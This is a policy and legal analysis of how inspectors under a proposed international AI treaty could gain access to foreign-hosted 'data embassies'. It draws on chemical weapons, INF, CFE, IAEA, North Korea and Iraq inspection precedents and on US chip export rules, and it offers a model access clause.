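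### Foreign facilities in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and almost every state belongs to it. Its main obligation covers what members do abroad as well as at home. Article I, in the text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, requires each member to destroy chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are in "any place under its jurisdiction or control".

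The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the American government's commentary, takes this phrase to mean any place where a state has legal or physical control of what happens, including its military bases and other government facilities abroad. The negotiators applied the test to places because they could not agree on when a state controls an object. For example, they disagreed about a chemical agent developed by a company located in one state but partly owned by another. The parties to an AI agreement could have the same dispute about a model that a partly state-owned company trained abroad, and a test based on places would avoid it. Under that test, a guest state arguably controls a hall if it decides who may enter, even if someone else owns the accelerators.

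The convention's Verification Annex contains the rules for inspecting such places. Part I, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, defines a "Host State" as one whose territory contains another state's facilities subject to inspection. The other state must be a member of the convention, but the host need not be. Part II, on the same site, covers three of the four combinations of member and non-member states that could arise with a data embassy.

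If both states are members, the guest has the rights and duties of the inspected state, and the host must "facilitate the inspection". Both receive notice at the same time. The host must admit the inspectors to the country immediately and, where necessary, help them reach the site within 12 hours of arrival.

If only the guest is a member, it must take "all necessary measures" to make the inspection possible, which includes persuading the host to accept the inspectors. If the host still refuses, the guest must show that it did everything it could. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a guest that shows this has not breached the convention, because the host's sovereignty limits what the convention can require.

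If only the host is a member, it must take all the measures that the annex would require of both states. It can also be excused if it shows that it tried and failed. The commentary describes this exception as narrower, because the foreign facility is there with the host's permission. The annex does not say whether the host must threaten to withdraw that permission. A host that could have ended a hosting agreement by giving notice, but did not, would find it hard to claim that it had taken all necessary measures.

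This excuse would weaken an AI agreement, because a host could promise inviolability to a guest outside the agreement and then claim that the promise prevented it from giving inspectors access. Drafters could deny the excuse to any host that signed its hosting agreement after joining the AI agreement.

The annex also requires a host to open its own facilities to inspectors even when they stand on a non-member's base. Without a similar rule for AI, a host could put its own accelerators in a friendly guest's data embassy and use the guest's protection to hide a training run.

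Private companies complicate the division of duties. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* reports that negotiators generally understood a state's "facility" to mean a military base or other government-owned site. Responsibility for a private facility falls on the state where it stands, unless the facility is in a place that a non-member controls. In the hypothetical case, a cloud company operates the accelerators and may own them, so the guest could say that the host was responsible for the inspection, and the host would reply that it is not allowed to enter the hall. An AI agreement should therefore assign the duty to whichever state controls entry.

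### Soviet inspectors at American bases

In the INF Treaty of 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that week that Soviet inspectors would visit bases in Britain, West Germany, Belgium and Italy to count 429 American missiles. Those four countries were not parties to the treaty, so it could not oblige them to admit the inspectors.

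Three days later, the United States signed a separate agreement with these four countries and the Netherlands (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, 1991). The five hosts agreed to allow the inspections on their territory and accepted only the obligations stated in the agreement. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its own bases.

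The agreement gave the hosts little opportunity to delay an inspection:

- They had 15 days to object to a proposed inspector, and only on the ground of a criminal offence or an earlier expulsion.
- They had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight.
- They had to get the team to the site within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming it. The Americans might tell them which site it was only an hour before the team left the airport.

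In return, a host could nominate escorts, help examine the inspectors' equipment and choose the route to the base. The United States also promised not to accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts without their consent.

This arrangement would suit a guest state that had joined an AI agreement when its host had not. The host could sign a short access agreement without accepting any limits on its own AI development, and might also avoid a long ratification debate. President Reagan needed the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty, but he sent the agreement with the hosts only "for the information of the Senate", according to FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. Other countries might require a parliamentary vote on either kind of agreement.

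### Split duties in the CFE Treaty

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, many of which had forces stationed abroad. Russia left the treaty in 2023 and NATO's members suspended it, but its inspection rules remain the most detailed example of how a host country and a country with forces stationed there can share the work of handling inspections.

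FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* sets out the rules and calls the guest the "stationing State Party". At a site that held only the guest's treaty-limited weapons, the guest took over the inspected state's rights and duties and was in charge of the escorts. At a site that held both states' equipment, each state handled the inspection of its own.

The protocol also covered buildings that one state used by agreement with another, a description that fits a data embassy. Inspectors could enter such a building only if the state using it had a representative on the escort team. That state could have blocked an inspection by sending nobody, so the protocol required it to have a liaison officer available for as long as the inspectors were in the country. The American commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes taking part as both a right and an obligation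 of the United States. An AI agreement could use the same rule against a guest state that failed to answer a request for entry, as Estonia's agreement allows Estonia to do.

Two other features of the protocol would be dangerous to copy. The state using a building had to carry out its inspection duties only "to the extent consistent with the agreement on utilisation". If an AI agreement included these words, a guest state could argue that it had no duty to open its premises because its hosting agreement made them inviolable.

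The protocol also let escorts refuse entry to any space reached only through doors up to two metres wide. This worked for tanks because they do not fit through such doors. A standard server rack is about 60 centimetres wide, so under the same rule a guest could install every accelerator in the hypothetical case where inspectors had no right to enter.

### Why a data embassy differs from a military base

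Under these treaties, as with a data embassy, the host controls entry to the country and the guest controls the site. An AI agreement could therefore reuse their rules on notice, visas, escorts and travel with few changes.

The comparison is much weaker for inviolability. Military bases usually lack the protection that embassies have, and the 1987 agreement preserved each host's authority to enforce its laws within its jurisdiction, except where it had agreed otherwise. The United States had already consented to the inspections in the INF Treaty, so only the hosts' permission was missing. For a data embassy, the guest's permission is usually harder to obtain than the host's. The 1987 agreement did not have to set aside an inviolability clause, so it does not show that a general promise of access would override one.

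The rules on foreign facilities in these three treaties do not mention embassies as places to inspect. The 1987 agreement and the chemical weapons annex refer to diplomatic inviolability to protect inspectors. Under the annex, inspectors' living quarters have the same inviolability as a diplomat's home, and the American commentary says this includes hotel rooms.

An embassy could still fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it is a government facility abroad and the sending state controls what happens there. On this reading, every member has already agreed to inspections of its embassies. A member that wanted to keep inspectors out would reply that no state gives up a protection as important as embassy inviolability by implication. It could cite the annex's rule that any waiver of an inspector's immunity "must always be express".

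British practice gives this reply some support. In February 1991, a member of parliament asked when officials could enter a foreign mission to check for illegal arms, and the minister answered that the Vienna Convention required the head of mission's consent (Hansard, 1991). The British lawyer Rosalyn Higgins recounts that Libya refused to let its embassy be searched for weapons during the 1984 siege. But both examples concern the host's own officials and predate the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they do not settle whether its members have consented to international inspections. Drafters of an AI agreement should avoid the question by naming data embassies and each protection they want waived.

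Evidence is also easier to destroy at a data embassy than at a missile base. A system administrator could delete a training log in minutes, while a base commander cannot hide dozens of missiles in the nine hours before inspectors arrive. A clause granting advance access would therefore also have to impose a duty to preserve records or provide for monitoring equipment to be installed before any inspection.

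### Changes to the draft AI treaty

The monitoring rules in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would cover any data embassy large enough to be relevant to AI development. But the draft requires the host state to admit challenge inspectors, and the host has promised not to enter the data embassy.

The older treaties offer solutions to several problems with applying the draft to data embassies. The draft does not make clear whether the host or the guest is the "Party being inspected". The chemical weapons annex defines its equivalent term to include a member whose facility is on a host's territory. The annex also prevents a state from delaying an inspection past a deadline by rejecting inspectors. Members accept or reject inspectors from a list in advance, and a member cannot have anyone removed from the inspection team after receiving notice of an inspection.

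The draft counts a challenge inspection against the yearly allowance of the state where it takes place, so a host and its guests share one allowance. The CFE protocol treated challenge inspections the same way, but it counted a routine inspection against the quota of the state whose forces were inspected, even if those forces were abroad. An AI agreement could likewise count every inspection of a data embassy against the guest's allowance. The host's full allowance would then apply to its own sites, and a guest could not reduce its exposure by moving its data embassy to a country that already received many inspections.

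Drafters would also have to specify whose inspectors the guest must admit. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to support independent checks by the United States and China, in addition to any joint system. A waiver that named only the international inspectorate would not cover an American or Chinese government team.

### Four ways to write the permission

The AI agreement could include a waiver in which each member promises not to rely on inviolability against the agreement's inspections. This one clause would cover every data embassy whose host and guest were both members. It should state that joining the AI agreement counts as giving any approval that a hosting agreement requires. Otherwise, a guest whose hosting agreement copied Estonia's Article 3 could accept inspections in principle and still insist that its authorised representative approve each visit. The waiver would not bind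 a guest that stayed outside the AI agreement.

The host and guest could amend their hosting agreement to allow inspections, even if the guest never joined the AI agreement. Under Article 9 of Estonia's agreement, in the text before the Chambre des Députés, the two governments can amend it in writing. An amendment takes effect 30 days after the second government confirms that it has completed its constitutional procedures, so this could be much faster than termination, which takes 24 months. But the guest has to agree, and each pair of states needs its own amendment. If ten hosts had eight guests each, governments would have to negotiate 80 texts. One model for avoiding this is the OECD's 2016 tax convention, which modifies many bilateral tax treaties at once, provided that both partners to a treaty have listed it.

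The AI agreement could include a **priority clause** stating that it prevails over any hosting agreement between its members, whenever signed. This would defeat the argument that a specific promise to protect one room still applies despite a general duty to open data centres. However, a priority clause only decides which of two conflicting obligations applies, so the agreement must also contain a clear duty to admit inspectors to data embassies. If the guest is not a member, the priority clause has to go in the hosting agreement, because the guest has not accepted the AI agreement.

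Members could agree not to host a data embassy for any state that rejects inspections. A revised version of the CFE Treaty, which was signed in 1999 but never came into force, offers a partial model. According to the text from the OSCE, the European security organisation, a member could keep weapons limited by the treaty in another member's territory only in conformity with international law, the host's explicit consent or a Security Council resolution. The host had to give that consent in advance, and it had to remain in effect. An AI agreement could also bar hosts from consenting unless the guest accepts inspections.

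Of these options, only a ban puts pressure on a guest that refuses to sign anything. It would work slowly on existing data embassies, because a host bound by Estonia's terms must give two years' notice. It would also need restrictions on chip sales to non-members, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft, to discourage guests from moving to a host outside the AI agreement.

The options work best together. The waiver and priority clause cover members, the amendment covers guests that will accept inspections but reject the AI agreement's other terms, and the ban gives other guests a reason to negotiate. Saudi Arabia could include permission for inspections from the start, in the bilateral agreement for each Private Hub.

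### A model clause

The following clause is a suggestion for an AI agreement and does not appear in any existing treaty. A host and guest could adapt its first three paragraphs for a hosting agreement.

> **Access to data embassies**
>
> 1. Each Party consents to inspections under this Agreement at any data embassy that it hosts or that another state hosts for it. This consent serves as any approval required by a hosting agreement.
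>
> 2. A guest state shall not rely on the protection of any of the following to prevent or limit such an inspection:
>
>    (a) Premises. Inspectors, and escorts accepted by both states, may enter every part of the data embassy.
>
>    (b) Equipment. Inspectors may examine, test and seal any machine in the data embassy, whoever owns it, and may attach approved monitoring devices.
>
>    (c) Archives. Inspectors may read and copy job logs, code, settings, training data and saved weights, and may repeat computations, as far as necessary to determine compliance. All other archives remain inviolable.
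>
>    (d) Communications. Inspectors may measure and sample traffic inside the data embassy and across its boundary, and may limit that traffic where this Agreement so provides. The guest state shall supply the keys needed to read the samples.
>
> 3. This article gives the host state's authorities no right of search or seizure, and no right of entry except as accepted escorts.
>
> 4. This article prevails over any hosting agreement between Parties, whenever concluded. No Party shall host a data embassy for a state that has not accepted paragraphs 1 to 3, here or in the hosting agreement. For hosting agreements already in force, this ban applies from the earliest date the host can lawfully end them.
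>
> 5. If a guest state leaves this Agreement, paragraphs 1 to 3 continue to apply for 24 months to computing done before it left.

Paragraph 2(c) lists types of record because a waiver of all archives would expose the guest's tax files and population register. The list will cause disputes over borderline records. For example, if a ministry had trained a model on the population register, the register would also be training data. Inspectors would then need managed access procedures that let them check the training run without reading citizens' records.

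Paragraph 3 is meant to reassure a guest that may be willing to admit an international team but still fears that the host will use the visit to search for something else. Paragraph 5 is meant for a guest that leaves the agreement when it learns that an inspection is coming. It would be hard to enforce against a government that had already broken its other promises, but the host could use it as a legal basis for letting the inspectors in.

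The clause waives only the guest state's protections. If a private developer rents racks in the data embassy, its model weights may not count as the guest state's archives, and the developer could claim them as trade secrets. The guest state would have to make cooperation with inspectors a condition of the rental contract, or one of the two states would have to require it by law.

### If the guest waives only the premises

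A guest state might offer to let inspectors into the server room while keeping its other protections. Inspectors could then stand in front of a server without being allowed to read anything stored on it, so the concession would be smaller than it looked.

The table shows what each further waiver would add, assuming a hosting agreement with Estonia's clauses.

| Protections waived | What inspectors could do | What the guest could still block |
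|---|---|---|
| Premises | Count accelerators, check the hall against its design and install their own cameras | Court orders affecting its machines, traffic samples, logs and repeated computations |
| Premises and equipment | Also obtain court orders to fit power sensors or test machines | Traffic samples, logs and repeated computations |
| Premises, equipment and communications | Also limit links between racks and sample traffic that contains no stored files | Logs, repeated computations and traffic that contains stored files |
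| All four | Also read the listed records and repeat parts of a training run | Archives outside the list |

Waiving the equipment's protection adds the least under Estonia's wording. It would matter much more in a hosting agreement modelled on the Red Cross's, because such an agreement would allow the guest to let inspectors into the room but forbid them to examine the machines.

A guest state could also waive the inviolability of its archives but still keep inspectors out of the room, by sending its training logs to the inspectorate's office. The inspectors could read the logs, but without an independent count of the accelerators or power readings from the racks, they could not tell whether the guest state had left out a training run.

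In the hypothetical case, a waiver of inviolability for the premises alone would let inspectors confirm that the hall held 72,000 accelerators and that nobody was removing any. The guest could still claim that the machines had run only finished models, and inspectors could not check this against the logs, which would remain inviolable.

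## Getting the guest state's consent

If the guest state has not signed a binding waiver, inspectors have to ask it for permission to enter, and it can refuse. The host state and the country that supplies the chips can pressure the guest state to agree, but each has its own reasons, which may differ from the aims of an AI agreement.

### Who can consent

Only Estonia's authorised representative can approve entry to its data embassy, and the text before the Chambre des Députés does not reserve this role for any particular office. Under the Vienna Convention, an ambassador can admit people to her embassy, but she could admit them to the data embassy only if Estonia had also named her as its representative. An official at Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications would also have to be named as the representative, even though that ministry agrees the lease conditions and the equipment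 with Luxembourg.

Article 3 mentions the representative's approval only for entry, and Article 6 does not say who can open the archives. The representative probably can, because Article 10 makes them responsible for "the implementation of this Agreement". Inspectors should still ask for written consent that names the records they want, because under general international law consent excuses an act only to the extent that the state agreed to it.

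Inspectors need the guest state's consent even if the operator gives permission and its technicians can unlock the hall. Once the guest state agrees, the operator could help, since it may know more than the guest state's officials about how the machines work.

An invasion would make it harder to tell who represents the guest state. Estonia created its data embassy partly in case it was invaded. An occupying power could install a government in Tallinn, and that government could name a new representative and invite inspectors of its choice. The agreement sets out what Luxembourg must do if it cannot identify a representative after termination, but it has no rule for two rival representatives while the agreement is in force. Luxembourg would have to decide which government to recognise.

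### Standing and case-by-case consent

The agreement requires "prior approval" but does not say that every visit needs separate approval. The representative could therefore sign a letter allowing a list of inspectors to enter at any time in the next year. The guest state could withdraw this standing consent whenever it wanted, unlike a binding waiver.

If the guest state must consent to each inspection, it learns what the inspectors are looking for before it decides. During a ten-day wait, the hypothetical site could perform another 6 × 10^25 calculations, and an administrator could delete the logs and remove the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

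Removing machines is slower. Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, so removing 70 of them would mean moving almost 100 tonnes of equipment where neighbours could see it. The utility would also still have the electricity records.

Under standing consent, inspectors could arrive at a few hours' notice, so a guest with something to hide would have to keep it hidden all the time. The letter would need a delay, perhaps 30 days, before any withdrawal took effect. Otherwise the guest could withdraw its consent when the inspectors arrived.

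A guest state that wants to consider each request could instead accept two conditions. A request would count as approved if the guest did not answer within 24 hours, and the operator would send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the log each day. This short code is calculated from the log and does not reveal its contents. If someone later changed or deleted the log, the inspectors would find that no file matched the code. The fingerprint would not expose a log that was false from the start.

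### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that it had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for the resulting waste, with signs of attempts to disguise them.

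On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The safeguards agreement provided for such inspections when the agency could not otherwise verify a declaration. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Events then moved quickly:

- On 25 February, the agency's board of governors looked at the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply.
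- On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.
- On 1 April, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.
- On 11 May, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply, but imposed no sanctions. China and Pakistan abstained.
- On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

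North Korea's refusal to allow a special inspection brought the matter to the Security Council within two months, but the inspection never took place. In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors. The deal postponed access to the disputed sites until much of the reactor project was complete. It collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

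### Reading a refusal

North Korea's refusal was informative because the agency already had physical evidence against the declaration and was asking about only two places. North Korea had a duty to cooperate, and the safeguards agreement had no general exemption for military sites. An innocent government could have cleared itself without giving up much. But the agency could not tell from the refusal how much plutonium North Korea had.

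Even an innocent guest state has good reasons to keep inspectors out of a data embassy. Its population register may be on the same machines as the training logs, and it may fear that one visit will lead to demands for more. If it has not joined the AI agreement, it has no duty to admit inspectors.

A refusal is much weaker evidence of a violation if inviolability leads many innocent guests to refuse too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a guest is training a forbidden model, and that 90% of violators would refuse a visit. If only 5% of innocent guests would refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 67%. If inviolability leads 60% of innocent guests to refuse, a refusal raises it to only 14%.

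Inspectors can make a refusal easier to interpret by asking for something an innocent guest state would probably accept, such as a count of the accelerators without access to any files. The guest's past behaviour also matters. A refusal from a guest that had admitted inspectors four times and withdrew its consent just after the site's electricity use doubled would be stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a refusal from a guest that had never admitted anyone.

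The rules can also attach a consequence to a refusal without deciding what the refusal means. North Korea's safeguards agreement let the board demand action it considered essential and urgent even while a dispute was in arbitration. Estonia's agreement has no such provision, so a guest state could keep inspectors out until the arbitrators decided.

### What the host can offer and withhold

A host can make inspections a condition of providing the land, the grid connection or the protection itself before it signs the hosting agreement. It has fewer options once the agreement is in force. Luxembourg must keep the Estonian premises in full working condition, so it could not cut off the power to force a visit. It also could not wait for the agreement to come up for renewal, because the agreement has no expiry date and continues until one side gives notice to terminate. The separate lease could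 have a fixed term, and Luxembourg could ask for inspection rights when the two sides renegotiated it.

A host that wanted lasting influence could grant power capacity in stages. If the hypothetical site needs about 94 megawatts, the host could connect 20 at first and promise to connect the rest after a successful inspection. It could also require an inspection before approving each new generation of accelerators, since a guest that wants to keep up with AI development will replace its machines every few years.

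However, hosts compete for these projects, and a guest could take its investment to a country that asked for less. Hosts with something scarce to offer, such as spare power or a reliable supply of advanced chips, are best placed to insist, but access to the chips depends on another government. Saudi Arabia was not among the 18 countries with the freest access under the American chip rule of early 2025, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

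### American checks on exported chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the US Commerce Department, already sends officials to visit foreign buyers before or after a shipment. These end-use checks need the local government's cooperation, because American officials have no authority on its territory. BIS puts buyers it cannot verify on an Unverified List, and those buyers lose the exemptions that allow some exports without a licence. BIS's *Removals From the Unverified List* (2024) took a marine supplier in the United Arab Emirates off the list because BIS had verified it.

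Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a buyer can lose access to American goods if a government blocks a check. BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List after 60 days and start moving it to the much stricter Entity List after another 60. BIS does not have to prove that the buyer did anything wrong, so it avoids having to interpret a refusal.

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended a scheme for trusted buyers to data centres, allowing approved ones to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that four government departments would consider whether the applicant agreed to on-site checks by American officials, as well as its compliance record, business relationships and plans for protecting the technology. The applicant's national government also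 had to give assurances to the Commerce and State Departments. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg adds that the terms could include reporting requirements and extensive physical and digital security.

These terms would not have been enough for a data embassy. The operator could agree to a visit and the host could support it, but the guest state could still refuse to open the hall. BIS would also have needed an assurance from the guest state.

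The data-centre programme no longer exists. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split it into two authorisations, one for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, which could build around the world, and one for specified locations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also abolished the data-centre programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

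### The rule of November 2026

The rescission is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

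The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, about 1% of the number of accelerators in the hypothetical case.

The rule requires an exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. According to Holland & Knight, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the same refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a guest state that withheld customer records as inviolable archives could lose its supply of chips.

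The rule also gives the United States some influence after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing computing above the threshold to a restricted company, it needs a licence even for chips it already has. Sites that were doing so before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. A host might therefore press a guest for access to protect its own chip supply.

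### The arrangements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The governments have not published the details. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* cites people familiar with the deals, who said the deals included terms to stop the technology reaching foreign adversaries but would not describe the security conditions. The conditions may include site visits, but no public record confirms this.

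The UAE gained much easier access to advanced chips in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets its government agencies and approved companies receive them without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have this status until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must either have become American companies or apply. BIS judges applicants case by case, partly on their compliance record. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to prevent diversion.

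The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight American companies that qualify, including Microsoft and OpenAI. A foreign guest state is in none of the approved categories. If it brought its own accelerators to a data embassy in Abu Dhabi, the exporter would apparently need a licence, and BIS could require site visits as a condition. If the guest instead rented computing from G42, it might not count as an end user, and the United States could lose the chance to require those visits.

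The July rule did not extend the same treatment to Saudi Arabia, which still appears to need licences for advanced chips. The United States could therefore attach inspection terms to individual Saudi purchases. It would have many chances to do so if Humain goes ahead with its plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

### The limits of supplier pressure

If the United States were the guest state, these controls would not help other countries inspect its data centres. American officials would be checking an American site, and China or an international inspectorate would have to trust their report. The rules are also less strict for American companies. The November rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports.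 The controls would also give no leverage over a guest state that makes its own accelerators, unless it needed foreign equipment to produce them.

Supplier pressure also weakens after delivery. A government can threaten to withhold the next shipment, but the guest may already have enough machines for the forbidden training run. The guest may also expect the supplier to give way for reasons unrelated to what the data centres compute. For example, the July notice in the Federal Register justifies the UAE's new status partly by its military cooperation with the United States and its investments there.

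American checks also serve a different purpose from those an AI agreement would require. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states the aim of stopping restricted users from getting around export controls by renting computing in other countries. Suppose an approved company in the UAE trained a model with 10^27 calculations for its own use. An American official could confirm that the chips were in the right building and that no Chinese company was using them, and find nothing wrong, even though the run would be a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

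Supplier states could close this gap by making acceptance of the AI agreement's inspections a condition of their export licences. They would also have to let the inspectorate see the results, since American law restricts what BIS may disclose about licence applications. The condition would last only as long as the supplier kept it in force, and the American programme that took consent to on-site checks at data centres into account lasted barely two years.

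## Managed access to an AI data centre

A guest state that has agreed to an inspection still has tax files, a population register and perhaps a valuable model to protect. Managed access is a set of agreed limits that lets the state keep these secret while inspectors check whether it has trained a forbidden model. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains some of the most detailed rules for managed access.

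### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Any member of the convention may request a challenge inspection of a site that another member controls. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty a single council member could block one. Part X of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable for a site that the state has not declared:

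- The OPCW names the site to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team lands.
- Within 12 hours of the landing, the state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- Within 36 hours, it brings the team to the edge of the site. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the exact perimeter.
- Within 108 hours of the landing, the state must give access inside the perimeter.
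- The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

The state can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days after the first notice. In that time, the site in the hypothetical case could perform about 3 × 10^25 calculations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Five days is also long enough to move barrels of nerve agent, so the inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people. That exemption matters little for barrels, but an employee could carry a model out on a portable drive. Chemicals also leave traces in soil and waste water, which the team may sample from outside, whereas deleting a training log leaves no such traces.

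Inside the perimeter, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that the results don't reveal a company's recipe. Under "random selective access", it may open only a certain number or percentage of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.

In return, the state must give the inspectors "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches allow. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The state's right to protect its national security does not allow it to hide a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access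 they received.

Most of these rules would suit a data centre, but the ones on computers would not. Inspectors can usually do their work at a chemical plant with the computers off, but they visit an AI site to examine the computers, and switching a machine off erases its working memory.

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the OPCW has rehearsed them in exercises but never carried one out against an unwilling government. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses a possible request after the 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma and describes it as "uncharted territory". UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has dealt with members' lapses by milder means, such as informal clarifications and technical assistance.

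### Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol

The nuclear version of managed access is shorter and leaves more to negotiation. About 140 states have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than ordinary safeguards. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site its inspectors are already visiting.

Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It does not list what the state may cover, but the arrangements may not prevent the agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A similar rule for AI would let a guest choose what to cover, as long as inspectors could still rule out an undeclared training run.

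Article 7 does not list national security as a reason for managed access, and a guest state would probably want to add it. The United States obtained a broader exception in its own protocol, which excludes activities of direct national security significance. A guest state with that exception could close its whole data embassy to inspectors.

In September 2015, the IAEA accepted unusual limits on its inspection of Parchin, an Iranian military base where it suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Iranian technicians took the dust samples while the agency monitored the process. Similarly, a guest's technician could open a server rack while an inspector watched. But Iran had spent more than three years altering the location at Parchin, and the agency said this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

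### Iraq's presidential sites in 1998

Iraq cited sovereignty in refusing inspectors access to some of its buildings, as a guest state might do for a data embassy. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this with the IAEA. In December 1997, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM that it could not inspect "presidential and sovereign" sites under any circumstances, according to a United Nations report of April 1998.

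UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise, set out in a memorandum that he and Aziz signed on 23 February 1998. He sent it to the Security Council two days later (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*). Iraq promised unrestricted access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". Special procedures would apply at eight presidential sites.

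The main concession was an escort of foreign diplomats. Under the rules in Annan's *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, at least two senior diplomats would accompany each team to observe and report. UNSCOM and the IAEA still decided when to enter. They had to consider any Iraqi remarks about a particular building, but could then enter anyway.

Twenty diplomats and about 71 inspectors visited the sites between 26 March and 2 April. According to the reports in Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*, they looked briefly into about 1,000 buildings, took soil samples, photographed the sites from a helicopter and spot-checked some documents and computers. Iraq had had more than a month to prepare, and most of the buildings were empty. The inspectors found no documents or computers outside Baghdad. Iraq said it had cleared the sites because it expected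 a military strike.

The visits were a survey rather than a search. Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors, said the visits were designed to "establish our right to unrestricted access", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq*. Iraq nevertheless treated the empty buildings as proof of its innocence, saying in remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute that "the result was zero" because the allegations were false.

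The diplomats settled some misunderstandings, but Duelfer complained that a few of them argued Iraq's case against his experts. Iraq also insisted that no inspector enter a building without a diplomat, although the rules did not require this. The demand caused no trouble on a visit planned weeks ahead, but it would have made surprise inspections much harder. When Iraq objected to the helicopter photographs, it bypassed Duelfer and appealed to Annan. Annan supported the inspectors, but Duelfer warned that such appeals could undercut a chief inspector in later disputes.

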